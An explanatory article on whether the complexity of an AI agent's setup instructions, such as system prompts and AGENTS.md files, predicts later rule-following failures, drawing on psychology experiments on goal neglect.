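# Does the complexity of instructions given at setup predict later rule-following failures in AI agents?

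## What setup complexity is and what it has to be separated from

An AI agent usually receives rules before it starts work. A shop might give its refund agent five rules or fifty, and some will depend on the customer, the product or one another. The agent's *specification* is its whole set of instructions, and a *rule* is one requirement in it that an observer can judge kept or broken. *Setup complexity* is how many rules the specification holds, how many apply only under some condition, and how much they depend on one another. The question is whether setup complexity predicts which rules the agent later breaks, or whether failures come from the work the agent is doing at the time.

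The answer matters because developers can read a specification before the agent runs, but they can't know in advance which situations it will face, such as a customer with three orders and a disputed payment. If setup complexity predicts failures, developers can use the specification to estimate risk early. If it doesn't, they would do better to watch the agent at its difficult steps.

Some current advice assumes that the setup matters. Anthropic recommends keeping the instruction file for its coding agent, Claude Code, under 200 lines and warns that longer files "reduce adherence". It also provides a command that checks these files for outdated or conflicting rules. Evidence for such advice was limited as of May 2026, when *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) noted that no controlled comparison, changing one feature at a time, had validated the guidance it reviewed.

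### Agents, system prompts and instruction files

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools, which are programs that let it look up an order, edit a file or send a payment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment "with little to no human oversight". An agent works in a loop, which OpenAI (2025) describes in its Model Spec, a public account of how its models should behave. The model requests a tool, the software runs it and appends the result to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer text. So a rule given at the start of the run may not apply until the fortieth step, after a lot of other text has been added.

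The *system prompt* is text that the developer places before the conversation to set the model's behaviour. Users often don't see it. In Anthropic's interface, it comes before every message and takes precedence when a user asks for something different. (OpenAI reserves "system" messages for itself and calls the outside company's text "developer" messages.) Developers can also add rules later. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* gives the example of a long session in which the developer decides, after dozens of turns, that all database queries must now take a certain form. Rules added this way are not part of the setup, so a count made at the start will miss them.

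For coding agents, an *instruction file* does much the same job. It is a plain text file in the project's folder, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that holds build commands, coding conventions and warnings. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as a long-term memory that spares developers from explaining the same rules in every session. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) found instruction files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular code repositories, with a median length of 818 words.

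When a session starts, the agent's software finds the file and adds its contents to the prompt. They stay there for the whole run, according to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026). Anthropic's *Give Claude context* explains that Claude Code delivers the file as a user message directly after the system prompt, and that every line is present on every request, though the current task may need only two of those lines. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the software introduces the file with the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written". But Anthropic calls the contents "context, not enforced configuration", and a developer who needs to guarantee that a rule is followed has to block the forbidden action in software.

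### The parts of setup complexity

Even counting the rules requires deciding what counts as one rule. A sample file on the website for the AGENTS.md format has the line "Single quotes, no semicolons", which contains two rules because an agent can follow either one and break the other.

*Conditionality* concerns rules that apply only when a stated condition holds, such as "if the item cost more than 100 euros, ask a supervisor". It matters whether software or the model checks the condition. Claude Code lets developers tie a rule to certain files, and the software loads the rule only when the agent works with a matching file, so the model doesn't have to read it until then. When the condition is written in ordinary prose, the model has the rule from the start and has to work out whether it applies.

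Rules are *interdependent* if one changes when or how another applies, or if the agent cannot always follow both. "Send refunds to the original payment method" and "refund gifts to the person who received them" are interdependent because the gift rule overrides the payment rule for gift orders. An agent can follow both "explain every decision in full" and "keep replies under forty words" in some conversations but not in others. Anthropic warns that when two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

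*Running load* is the demand of the task at a given moment. It includes how many rules apply to the current step and how hard that step is.

### A refund agent in three versions

Suppose a customer wants to return an undamaged kettle. She bought it ten days ago for 40 euros and paid by card. The first version of the refund agent has five plain rules:

1. Look up the order before discussing a refund.
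2. State the amount in euros.
3. Send the money to the original payment method.
4. Do not promise a date on which the money will arrive.
5. End with the case number.

The second version also has five rules, but the middle three are now conditional. The agent must state the amount in euros if the customer paid in euros, use the original payment method if the purchase is less than thirty days old, and avoid promising a date if the customer paid by card. All three conditions hold for the kettle, so the right reply is the same as before. But the agent now has to check some facts it could previously ignore, which slightly increases the running load. This is hard to avoid because the developer writes the conditions at setup but the agent has to test them when a case arrives.

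The third version keeps the five plain rules and adds ten more about mattresses, gift cards, concert tickets and other products this customer never mentions.

| Version | Rules in the specification | Conditional rules | Rules that apply to the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five plain rules | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Five rules, three conditional | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Fifteen rules | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The fifteen-rule specification is three times as large, and ten of its rules depend on the product. The work has not changed, because the agent looks up the same order, the same five rules apply, and a reply that was correct under the first version is still correct.

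Picking five relevant rules out of fifteen is itself work, in a sense. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 directed the model to identify every instruction that might be relevant and then filter out those that do not apply, and ten extra rules give it more to filter. This work comes from the agent's specification and would be there whether the request concerned a toaster or a lamp, so it counts as setup complexity. If the agent with fifteen rules promises delivery dates more often than the agent with five because of the extra rules, the result is *interference*, a fall in compliance with one rule caused by the presence of others. The reason to suspect that idle rules could do this comes from psychology experiments on *goal neglect*, a person's failure to act on a rule that he or she understood and can still state.

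### What grows along with the rule count

The fifteen-rule agent is an artificially clean case, because when a real specification grows, several other things usually grow with it, and any of them could cause the extra failures.

- The text gets longer. Ten product rules might add two hundred words, and a model may do worse with a longer prompt whatever the words are about. A fair comparison would give the five-rule agent two hundred words of harmless product description.
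- More rules apply to each answer. Had the ten new rules concerned tone and layout, the reply about the kettle would have had to satisfy all fifteen, and the running load would have risen together with the setup.
- Conflicts become more likely. Five rules form 10 pairs and fifteen rules form 105, so the opportunities for a clash grow much faster than the count does.
- The task itself gets harder. Writing a reply of under forty words is easy. Writing one that also explains the decision, names the amount and ends with the case number is a tougher problem for any writer.

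The last of these causes the most difficulty for research on language models, and it is central to Kutomanov's critique of existing tests in *Instruction Capacity* (2026). When all the rules constrain the same piece of text, each new rule narrows the set of answers that would satisfy the others. A fall in compliance could then reflect either a limit on how many rules the model can handle or the difficulty of satisfying them all at once, and the data can't separate the two. Kutomanov adds that rules differ in difficulty, so compliance may be lower with fifteen rules than with five because the longer list happens to include harder rules. Position is another confounding factor, since putting ten new rules at the top of a file moves the old ones down.

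His own design shows how far an experimenter can separate these things. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. There are *m* rules, and the text contains *D* different words, each occurring *n* times, so the text is *D* × *n* words long and the rules require *m* × *n* replacements. No rule affects what another requires, so an answer is correct exactly when each part is correct on its own.

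Suppose there are 10 rules and a text of 100 different words that each occur ten times. The text has 1,000 words and calls for 100 replacements. With 20 rules and 200 different words that each occur five times, the length and the number of replacements are the same, but the model has to use twice as many rules. Some other things still change, because the list of rules is ten lines longer and the text is more varied. The design is also unlike real work, where rules share a text and depend on each other. And because every rule gets used, it doesn't test the effect of irrelevant rules, such as how the mattress rules affect the model's handling of the customer with the kettle.

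### Crossing the setup with the work

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to vary both the complexity of the setup and the demands of the job. The simplest plan uses the refund agent's five-rule and fifteen-rule specifications and gives each a light job and a heavy one. The light job is the kettle return. In the heavy job, the customer returns six ordinary household items from three orders, paid for with two different cards, and gets one of the order numbers wrong. The same five rules apply in every run, and the experimenter scores only those five. The experimenter runs each specification on each job many times, because a model's output can vary from one run to the next.

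The figures below are invented. They give the percentage of the five shared rules that the agent would keep if each explanation were true.

| If this were true | Simple setup, light work | Complex setup, light work | Simple setup, heavy work | Complex setup, heavy work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the work matters | 95 | 95 | 80 | 80 |
| Only the setup matters | 95 | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Each takes its own toll | 95 | 85 | 80 | 70 |
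| A complex setup hurts only under heavy work | 95 | 95 | 80 | 60 |

Comparing the two specifications on the same job shows the effect of the setup, and comparing the two jobs under the same specification shows the effect of the work. Someone who compared only the two outer columns, a simple agent with easy work and a complex agent with hard work, would see a drop in every row but could not tell whether it came from the setup or the work. Comparisons between agents in ordinary use often have this weakness, because businesses with complicated rules tend to have complicated customers.

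In the bottom row, the specification is useless for predicting failures in easy cases but quite informative in hard ones, so a test that used only easy cases would miss this. A related problem arises when the light job is so easy that the agent follows nearly every rule under both specifications. Compliance cannot exceed 100%, so finding no difference there is weak evidence that the setup is harmless.

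### Prediction, causation and what to count

Setup complexity could predict failures without causing any. Long specifications may go with difficult tasks, as noted above, and failures can also lead developers to write longer specifications. Anthropic advises developers to add to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. Where developers follow that advice, files grow longest in the projects where the agent fails most, so a survey would find a correlation between long files and frequent failures even if each added line helped. That correlation is useful for deciding which agents to watch, as long as it holds up in new projects, but a developer who plans to delete half the file in the hope of better behaviour needs to know whether the file's complexity causes failures. Setup complexity could also cause some failures but predict very little, because the tasks themselves cause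 far more.

The choice of measure matters just as much. *Per-rule compliance* is the share of individual rules that the agent keeps, while *whole-specification compliance* is the share of answers or runs in which it keeps every rule. Whole-specification compliance can fall as rules are added even if no rule gets harder to keep, because there are more chances to break one. To show interference, a study has to measure compliance with the same rules as others are added. Counting rules that never come into play as kept can also inflate per-rule compliance. The agent with the kettle cannot break a rule about mattresses, and if a study counts all ten idle rules as kept, the fifteen-rule agent will score higher than the five-rule agent while making the same mistakes.

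## Experiments on people given rules they never use

Psychologists have run experiments similar to the kettle comparison, with people in place of agents. They teach everyone the same task, teach some participants one extra rule, tell those participants to disregard it, and then compare how well everyone follows the shared rules. All participants see the same displays and must give the same responses, so any difference has to come from what happened before the task began. In several of these experiments, people who had been taught the extra rule followed the shared rules less well, but in one sizeable series they did not.

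These psychologists look for goal neglect, a term that John Duncan and colleagues introduced in 1996. Neuropsychologists had already seen it in patients with frontal lobe damage. *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure*, Biondo's 2017 Cambridge doctoral thesis, recounts a case from Alexander Luria in which a patient had only to press a button when a light came on. The patient could recall the instruction perfectly well but did not press the button. Duncan's group showed that healthy adults do something similar when a task is new and has enough parts.

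### The letter-monitoring task

Duncan's group tested for neglect with a letter-monitoring task, which other researchers have since reused with small changes. *Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed* (Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues, 2017) describes one version. The screen first shows WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT for one second. Ten pairs of characters then appear one after another, with one character on each side of the centre. Each pair stays for 200 milliseconds, followed by a gap of the same length. The participant reads aloud any letters on the instructed side and ignores numbers. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears. Plus means "watch the right for the last three pairs" and minus means "watch the left". In half the trials, the participant has to switch sides.

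People who neglect the sign keep reading from the same side. Biondo reports that patients with frontal-lobe injuries did about as well as healthy people before the sign but worse after it, and that they did not hesitate or try to correct themselves. Healthy adults who made this error often looked surprised and embarrassed at the end, when they recited the rule they had just ignored.

The scoring separates neglect from general difficulty. The experimenter scores each trial on its last three pairs: 0 if the person read mostly from the correct side, 1 if mostly from the wrong side, and 0.5 for a tie or silence. The mean side error is the average over all trials. Someone who ignores every sign scores about 0.5, not 1, because half the signs point to the side the person is already watching. Accuracy on the first ten pairs separately measures how well the person copes with the pace of the task.

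Forgetting cannot easily explain the errors, because experimenters ask people to state the rules before and after the task. People also seem to see the sign, even though it is on the screen for only a fifth of a second. In *Same task rules, different responses*, Iveson, Tanida and Saito (2016) used a version of the task with shapes instead of letters, and all 72 participants said afterwards that they had seen the sign. The paper also cites a 1996 check in which Duncan's group added a second task that did stop people from detecting the sign, and those people noticed the problem and reported it.

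### An adding rule that never applied

The experiment most directly relevant to unused rules used a feature-match task, which Duncan's group published in 2008. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) explains that each trial shows two digits, usually with a coloured shape around each, and that the right response depends on how the shapes compare.

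| What appears | What to do |
|---|---|
| The shapes differ in both colour and form | Nothing |
| The shapes match in one of the two | Press the key on the side of the larger digit |
| The shapes match in both | Nothing |
| There are no shapes around the digits | Add the digits and say the total |

Everyone learned the three rules for digits with shapes. One group also learned and practised the adding rule. The experimenters then told this group that digits without shapes would not appear in the main part of the experiment, and none did. The other group never heard of the adding rule. Both groups then did the same task.

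People who neglected a rule performed a simplified version of the task throughout. Many pressed a key when the shapes matched in both colour and form, as though two matches called for the same response as one. They could often still state the correct rule afterwards. Bhandari and Duncan report that people who had learned the adding rule were "much more likely" to simplify the task in this way.

The adding rule resembles the refund agent's rules about mattresses in that its condition never holds. If anything, the adding rule was easier to set aside, because the experimenters announced that it would not be needed, and a refund agent gets no such notice. The group with the adding rule had also practised it, which meant spending time on another kind of trial and another kind of response. Some of their worse performance may therefore have come from the practice rather than from knowing the rule.

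A second experiment from 2008 used a letter-monitoring task with two blocks, one in which people reported letters and one in which they summed numbers. Some participants received the instructions for both blocks at the start, while others received each set just before the relevant block. According to Iveson and colleagues, those who received everything at the start more often ignored the plus or minus sign. Both groups eventually learned and used all the rules, so the difference can't be attributed to one group having an unfamiliar extra task. The experiment compared when people received the rules, and developers make a similar choice when they decide whether to put a rule in the system prompt or send it later.

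Roberts and Anderson (2014), in *Task structure complexity and goal neglect in typically developing children*, adapted the feature-match experiment for 66 children aged 7 to 11. Half the children learned three matching rules and half learned four. After practice, the experimenters told the four-rule group to ignore the extra rule, so all the children did the same three-rule task. The children who had learned the extra rule showed more neglect. This replication makes it less likely that the 2008 result was specific to older adults.

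A later brain-imaging study, *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, varied whether people had two or four rules to use during a run. A cue called for only one rule at a time, so the work at any moment stayed the same. People missed more targets with four rules. This is weaker evidence about rules people never use, because participants had to be ready to apply any of the four.

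### Harder work without more neglect

In 2008, Duncan's group tested whether overload during a task causes neglect by raising the number of characters in each frame of the letter-monitoring task from two to four. Iveson and colleagues (2016) report that people performed worse before the sign, but their neglect of the sign did not change. Duncan's group concluded that neglect depends on the complexity of the instructions, not on the load during performance.

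Biondo tested both parts of that conclusion with a task of her own. People watched a stream of 384 photographs of faces, each preceded by a brief symbol. After most symbols, they had to judge the expression by pressing one button for happy, another for sad, and neither for neutral. Two special symbols, which appeared 32 times in total, changed the task for the next photograph only. After one, people had to judge whether the face was male or female, and after the other, whether the photograph was in colour or in black and white. Biondo counted it as neglect when someone pressed the happy or sad button for one of these 32 photographs. A card showing the two special symbols stayed in view throughout.

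Biondo's Experiment 3 had 64 participants in three groups. Twenty-four learned only the basic rules. Another 24 also learned that if three faces appeared together, they should pick the blurred face whose expression matched the middle one. Just before the task started, she told them that no three-face displays would appear. The remaining 16 learned the same extra rule and then saw 16 displays where it applied.

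| Groups compared | What differed | Z | Effect size r | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules and unused extra rule | Instructions | −2.92 | −.42 | .007 |
| Basic rules and used extra rule | Instructions and work | −3.22 | −.51 | below .004 |
| Unused extra rule and used extra rule | Work | −0.76 | −.12 | .45 |

The unused rule alone raised neglect by an amount psychologists would usually call moderate to large. Using the rule caused no detectable further increase. The groups did not differ significantly in age or in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, so those do not explain the result.

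Biondo began with 16 people in each group and later added eight to the basic group and eight to the unused-rule group. Adding participants after looking at the data can raise the risk of a false positive, but she reports that the main results were the same before the additions. The people in the basic group were also part of the sample in her first experiment.

A bigger problem with the finding that harder work did no harm is that using the rule may not have been harder than merely knowing it. The extra displays were supposed to make the work harder, but they made up only 16 of the 384 trials and had no measurable effect on how people handled ordinary faces. On the ordinary trials, the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (χ²(2) = 3.1, p = .21) or reaction time (χ²(2) = 1.1, p = .57).

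Biondo therefore ran Experiment 4, with 32 new participants and no extra rule. She put black rectangles over the eyes and mouths of the faces, which makes an expression hard to read. Half the participants saw these masks on 87.5% of the photographs, and the other half saw them on 12.5%. This time the manipulation worked, and people who saw mostly masked faces made more mistakes on ordinary trials (Z = −2.56, r = −.45, p = .01). But they neglected the special symbols about as often, 7.9 times on average compared with 7.5 for people who saw few masks (t(30) = −0.18, p = .86).

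This null result is imprecise because each group had only 16 people and neglect varies enormously from one person to the next. The averages and the test statistic imply a 95% interval from about four fewer neglect errors under heavy masking to between four and five more. Four more would be a substantial increase on a base of 7.5. A stricter measure, the share of special photographs on which people pressed exactly the right button, fell from 48.4% to 39.3%. That drop was not significant either (p = .16), but it is little evidence that the masks made no difference.

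The masks also made only one of the jobs harder. Hiding the eyes and mouth interferes with judging an expression, but it doesn't hide the colour of the photograph and probably does little to hide whether the face is male or female. Experiment 4 is a fair test of whether difficulty in the main job makes people neglect a rarer rule, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the rarer rule is itself hard to carry out.

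### Extra rules that made no difference

The strongest evidence against the idle-rule effect comes from the 2017 experiments by Iveson and colleagues, who tested 151 younger and 92 older adults on letter-monitoring. Everyone learned at least three rules: report letters only, follow the opening instruction, and follow the sign. In the first experiment, some people also learned a fourth rule, to ignore lower-case letters, and some of the younger adults learned a fifth, to ignore anything in red. No lower-case letters or red characters ever appeared. Older adults had an average side error of 0.18 with either three or four rules. Younger adults averaged 0.05 with three or four rules and 0.04 with five.

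In a second experiment the lower-case letters did appear, so people had to use the extra rule. In a third, with younger adults only, the extra rule was to switch from letters to numbers if a character turned red, but no character ever did. Across the three experiments the number of rules did not predict neglect in either age group.

This result is not very informative for the younger adults, because the task was so easy for them that they almost never neglected the sign. It is more informative for the older adults, who neglected the sign often enough for an increase to show. With 46 people under each kind of instructions, the analysis should have picked up an effect as large as the one Biondo found. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations fit the same data. It favoured a model without the number of rules by about three to one, which is modest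 support for no effect and stronger evidence than simply failing to find one.

The results may disagree because the extra rules were of different kinds. "Ignore lower-case letters" narrows an existing rule, while the adding rule in 2008 and the three-face rule in Biondo's experiment each introduced a new type of display with its own procedure. Iveson and colleagues suggest that neglect comes from competition between overlapping sets of rules rather than from the number of rules, and Bhandari and Duncan had already found that the way rules are grouped matters. If either idea is right, counting rules is a poor way to measure setup complexity, and two specifications of the same length could harm rule-following to very different degrees.

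### The link with fluid intelligence

Some people are far more prone to neglect than others. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) gave 88 adults two tasks with five rules each and a little over two seconds to respond to each display. The adults also took Cattell's Culture Fair, a test of fluid intelligence that uses novel problems. Rule-following correlated with the Cattell score at .57, so one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Conventional memory tests, such as repeating a list of digits or remembering words between sums, correlated with the Cattell score at .35 to .45.

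Duncan and colleagues counted a rule as neglected if a person got fewer than a quarter of its trials right, and by that standard people neglected 28% of the rules. They could still state the rule correctly at the end in 65% of those cases but not in the other 35%, so ordinary forgetting plays some part. Forgetting does not explain the link between neglect and fluid intelligence, because the correlation was still .57 after the researchers left out every rule that a person had failed to recall.

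Everyone in the 2012 study learned the same number of rules, so the study alone cannot show that longer instructions cause neglect. The children's experiment varied the number of rules. Roberts and Anderson distinguished occasional slips from systematic failures to follow a rule. Children with lower fluid intelligence made more slips whether they had learned three rules or four, but they had more systematic failures only if they had learned the fourth, useless rule. Duncan's group had found a similar pattern in 2008, when longer instructions impaired people with low scores the most. An extra rule can therefore affect some people greatly and others not at all, so whether it looks harmful on average may depend on who takes part.

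Many of these studies recruit middle-aged and older volunteers, partly because fluid intelligence declines with age and researchers want a wide range of scores with enough people at the low end. The average age in Biondo's Experiment 3 was about 60. But other changes that come with age can make the results harder to interpret. In Biondo's first experiment, neglect correlated only −.24 with fluid intelligence, and the correlation shrank to a non-significant −.12 once she controlled for age. Among the older adults in the 2017 experiments, reaction time predicted neglect, and the link with fluid intelligence disappeared once the researchers controlled for speed. Some of older adults' apparent difficulty with complex instructions may therefore be difficulty keeping up with the task.

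### Cues, response codes and speed

Biondo's own results also contain a clear exception to the claim that the demands of the moment don't matter. In her first experiment, each of 64 people had one special symbol with an obvious meaning (a little man for "judge male or female" or a paint palette for "judge colour") and one arbitrary symbol (a hash or a slash). Out of 16 occasions for each symbol, participants neglected the obvious one a median of 0 times and the arbitrary one a median of 3 times (z = 4.74, r = .46, p < .0001).

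She found the same thing in a letter-monitoring task with 58 people. Half saw an arrow pointing to the side they should watch, and the other half saw a diamond for left and a rectangle for right. The mean side error was 0.05 with arrows and 0.26 with arbitrary shapes. Participants also neglected arbitrary symbols more often in Experiments 3 and 4, and *When knowledge is not enough* (2007) reports that neglect in preschool children varied with the clarity of the cue. These findings are much more consistent than those on rules people are given but never use.

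When people neglected an arbitrary symbol, they pressed the happy or sad button about as fast as on an ordinary trial, with medians of 0.83 and 0.84 seconds. If they had recognised the symbol as special and then failed to hold back the usual response, the struggle should have slowed them down. Biondo interprets this to mean that they did not register the symbol as special, even though they knew what it meant. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it rests on a failure to find a difference.

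Biondo classes the clarity of a cue as a demand made during the task, because it affects how easily a person picks up the cue when it arrives. It could equally count as part of the setup, because people have to memorise a rule such as "diamond means left" before the task begins, while an arrow needs no learning. In the letter-monitoring task, the people with arbitrary shapes also did worse on the first part of each trial, before any shape had appeared (88% correct against 97%), so the arbitrary code may have burdened them from the start.

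In the 2016 experiment by Iveson and colleagues, all participants had the same three rules for watching circles and stars. Some said the ordinary Japanese words for the shapes, some said invented words ("sari" for a circle, "kuno" for a star), and some pressed keys. Invented words produced more neglect than ordinary ones, but this result has the same ambiguity, since either the additional learning or the effort of producing the words could explain it. The comparison between invented words and key presses is more helpful. Pressing keys at the required pace was much harder than saying the invented words, and people who pressed keys missed many more responses before the sign (18.8 on average, against 3.4). Yet the two groups neglected the sign equally often (p = .97). So a large increase in difficulty, with the amount to learn held roughly constant, again did not change how often people neglected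 the sign.

Two other results point the other way, but each has a flaw. In Biondo's letter-monitoring task, people either read letters or added numbers, which is harder, just before the side cue. On trials where they had to switch sides, neglect was higher after adding than after reading, at 0.12 versus 0.03 with arrows (p = .02) and 0.38 versus 0.28 with arbitrary shapes (p = .03). But she had not balanced the order of the trials. For instance, everyone's first trial put the adding before the cue, so if people neglect more at the beginning, adding would look worse than it is.

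In the remaining experiment of their 2017 paper, Iveson and colleagues shortened the gap between pairs from 200 to 160 milliseconds and kept the rules the same. Older adults had a mean side error of 0.46 at the faster pace and 0.30 at the slower one (t(44) = 2.43, p < .05), while younger adults showed no significant change. The older adults tested at the faster pace were on average nearly six years older than those tested at the slower one, and age had itself predicted neglect in the earlier experiments. The paper also gives two different averages for the slower group, 0.18 in one table and 0.30 in another, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

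Biondo proposes that the effect of difficulty depends on when it occurs and what it targets. Adding numbers immediately before a cue interferes with noticing it. Her masked faces did not interfere, perhaps because every special symbol came after at least three neutral faces, or six seconds in which people had no button to press. This explanation would reconcile most of the findings, but she proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it.

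None of these experiments tested every combination of instructions and task difficulty. Iveson and colleagues varied the instructions in three experiments and the speed in another. Biondo varied the difficulty of the faces only for people given the basic rules. In her three-group experiment, the harder task required the extra rule, so people who had never learned it could not do that task. The experiments therefore don't rule out that an unused rule mainly hurts the performance of people who are already struggling with the task.

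## How rules are grouped, and when in a task people start to fail

If rules that people never use can make them break other rules, then keeping the whole set in mind must make individual rules harder to follow. In 2008, Duncan's group proposed that people turn instructions into a *task model*, a mental structure that contains the rules and facts of a task and controls behaviour during it. The group thought of it as a working memory with limited capacity, in which rules compete and one that ends up weakly represented can stop influencing behaviour. This working memory would have to be unusual, with room for a long set of instructions, including rules that the person knows are irrelevant for now. Otherwise, those unused rules could not interfere with the others.

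Bhandari and Duncan tested a prediction of the theory that neglect depends on the total amount of instruction, and the prediction failed. Under this theory, a new rule takes up room whatever it is about, so it should raise the risk of neglecting each of the other rules by a similar amount. If that were right, counting the rules in a specification would be a reasonable way to measure setup complexity.

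They had reason to doubt it, because people usually cope with complicated activities by splitting them up. Someone driving to work first looks for the car keys and then locks the house, and knowing how to do one doesn't get in the way of the other. If people divide up rules in the same way, an extra rule should mostly interfere with the rules that are hard to separate from it.

### Vehicles and books

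The first experiment had 32 participants aged 40 to 67. Each did four tasks, and each task had two sub-tasks whose trials came up in random order. One task was about vehicles and books. In the simple form of the vehicles sub-task, the screen showed a motorbike with two letters in boxes below it. Participants had to touch the lower-case letter, or the dot beneath it if there was one. The dot appeared on a quarter of the trials, and performance on these critical trials was the main measure of neglect.

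The complex form added two rules for choosing a picture. The screen now showed four vehicles, and a plus or minus sign in the centre indicated which half to look at. That half contained a motorbike and a car, and participants had to pick the motorbike, then deal with the letters as before. The books sub-task had the same structure with different pictures and responses.

The picture rules were unrelated to the dot rule, and Bhandari and Duncan scored the two separately. People chose the right picture about 98% of the time. They had up to 20 seconds for each response and could not start until they had repeated all the rules correctly.

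Across the four tasks, each participant did every combination of simple and complex sub-tasks. Adding picture rules made people worse at the dot rule, or its equivalent, in the same sub-task (F(1,31) = 12.72, p < .01). Adding them to the other sub-task made no detectable difference (F = 0.02). A second experiment with 48 people showed the same pattern.

Pooling both experiments allows a comparison with the total number of rules held constant. In tasks with one simple and one complex sub-task, people got 92.4% of the critical trials right in the simple sub-task and 82.8% in the complex one. They had learned both sets of rules before starting, so the total cannot explain the gap of almost ten points. The other sub-task did have a small effect on ordinary trials in the pooled data. Bhandari and Duncan claim only that rules in the same sub-task matter much more than rules in the other one.

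The picture rules also added work, because people had to apply them before they reached the letters. Critical trials in the first experiment took about six seconds in complex sub-tasks and four in simple ones. To separate the effect of this extra work from that of the instructions, Bhandari and Duncan included blocks in which half the trials of a complex sub-task appeared in the simple form, with a single motorbike and no choice to make. People scored 84.0% on critical trials in simple form and 81.4% on those in full form, not a significant difference. In the second experiment the figures were 81.5% and 79.7%.

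However, both differences favour the simple trials. Roughly pooling them from the averages and test statistics gives an advantage of about two points, with a 95% interval from just above zero to about four. So lighter work may have helped a little, but far less than having fewer rules in the sub-task.

The second experiment also tested whether the order of the instructions determines how people group the rules. Half the participants heard all the rules for one sub-task and then all the rules for the other. The rest heard the picture rules for both, then the rules for choosing a letter or line, then the exceptions. The order made no detectable difference, and people who heard the mixed version often rearranged the rules by sub-task when reciting them. With 24 people hearing each version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the grouping seems to have come from the task,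 in which each kind of picture had its own rules.

Grouping does not explain the experiments on unused rules very well. The adding rule from 2008 should have been easy to keep separate, yet it increased neglect, while the rule to ignore lower-case letters belonged to the same job as the other letter-monitoring rules and had no effect on neglect. Perhaps learning a second sub-task increases neglect by itself, and making that sub-task more complex adds little. Bhandari and Duncan's experiments could not show such an effect because all participants always had two sub-tasks.

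### Forgotten rules and borrowed responses

Bhandari and Duncan counted it as a major failure when someone got at most half of a sub-task's critical or ordinary trials right. The first experiment had 30 major failures on critical trials, and in 9 of them the participant later described the rules wrongly in a way that explained the errors. In the second experiment, this was true of 23 of 48 such failures. Forgetting could account for about 40% of these failures across the two experiments, which is a lot for a phenomenon defined as failing to follow rules that people still know. Forgetting does not explain the effect of grouping, because Bhandari and Duncan removed these cases before analysing that effect.

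People ignored the special symbol in only 11 of the 30 failures in the first experiment and 6 of the 48 in the second. In 20 of those 48, they mixed up the two symbols that distinguished critical trials from ordinary ones.

Another common error, which accounted for 8 of the 30 failures and 17 of the 48, was giving the wrong response on critical trials, often one from the other sub-task or from a task the person had already finished. Rules from the other sub-task could therefore still interfere, although making that sub-task more complex did not measurably increase failures on critical trials.

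### The first ten trials

To find out when the failures began, Bhandari and Duncan followed all 78 of these cases from one critical trial to the next. They identified the most common error in each case and calculated how often people made it at each point in the task. At the start, people responded correctly about 40% of the time and made this error equally often. Over the next ten trials or so, correct responses fell almost to zero and people made the error almost every time. They also got faster, as they would if they were forming a habit.

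Bhandari and Duncan conclude that people start to go wrong when they first try to act on the instructions. If these people had already lost the rule because the instructions were too much to take in, they should have been wrong from the first trial. People have to search through what they have learned for the rule they need, and other rules in the same sub-task make them more likely to settle on the wrong one. Once they have made that choice a few times, they keep making it.

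The end of this curve partly reflects how Bhandari and Duncan selected the cases. They looked only at people who mostly failed, which leaves out anyone who started badly and soon recovered. Biondo notes that people who recovered from neglect in the 1996 experiments usually did so substantially and often completely. The start of the curve is more informative, because this selection would make early success look rarer than it was.

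The early onset also weakens the evidence from the simplified trials, because people practised a complex sub-task in its complex form. If the heavier work led them to settle on a wrong response during those first attempts, they would probably have kept making it on easier trials. The simplified trials show that the current trial's load matters little once a habit has formed, but not whether the habit came from the instructions or from the work in the first few trials. Giving people the complex instructions but only simple trials at the beginning would separate these two explanations.

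### Three explanations of neglect

The original task-model theory and Bhandari and Duncan's revision of it differ on when a rule fails. A third explanation comes from research on prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when a particular event occurs. Many researchers in that field think people have to keep checking for the event, and that this checking uses attention the main task also needs.

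| Explanation | What goes wrong | Expected pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at instruction | The rule drops out before the task begins | Wrong from the first occasion, in a long run |
| Failed retrieval | The rule is in memory, but the person does not bring it to mind when the event occurs | Mixed at first, then consistently right or wrong |
| Lapse of monitoring | The person stops checking for the event | Scattered errors at any point, with correct responses in between |

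Biondo used the timing of errors to test the monitoring explanation against the task-model explanation. She expected a faulty task model to produce unbroken runs of errors near the start, whether the fault arose during the instructions or in the first few trials, so her analysis cannot distinguish the first two explanations in the table.

Her measure divides a person's special trials into runs of errors and runs of correct responses. It is *H* = −Σ *y* ln *y*, summed over all the runs, where *y* is the length of a run as a fraction of all the special trials. A low value means the errors are clumped together. Suppose someone makes five errors in 16 trials. If the errors are on trials 1 to 4 and trial 6, *H* is 0.99. If they are spread out so that there are ten runs, *H* can be 2.13.

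In the task with photographs of faces, people whose errors came early also had more clumped errors, after Biondo controlled for the number of errors (p = .004). She found no such link in the letter-monitoring task (p = .49), but she had only 22 sequences there, with eight usable trials in each, and could easily have missed one. She suggests that both explanations are right, with faults in the task model causing most early errors and lapses of monitoring causing most later ones.

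The result from the faces task may be partly an artefact. Biondo points out that *H* rises as an error moves from the edge of the sequence towards the middle. A single error cannot be clumped or scattered, yet it gives an *H* of 0.23 on the first of 16 trials and 0.88 on the eighth. Since most people's errors centred on the first half of the task, early errors would have looked more clumped even if they had fallen at random. Controlling for the number of errors does not remove this bias.

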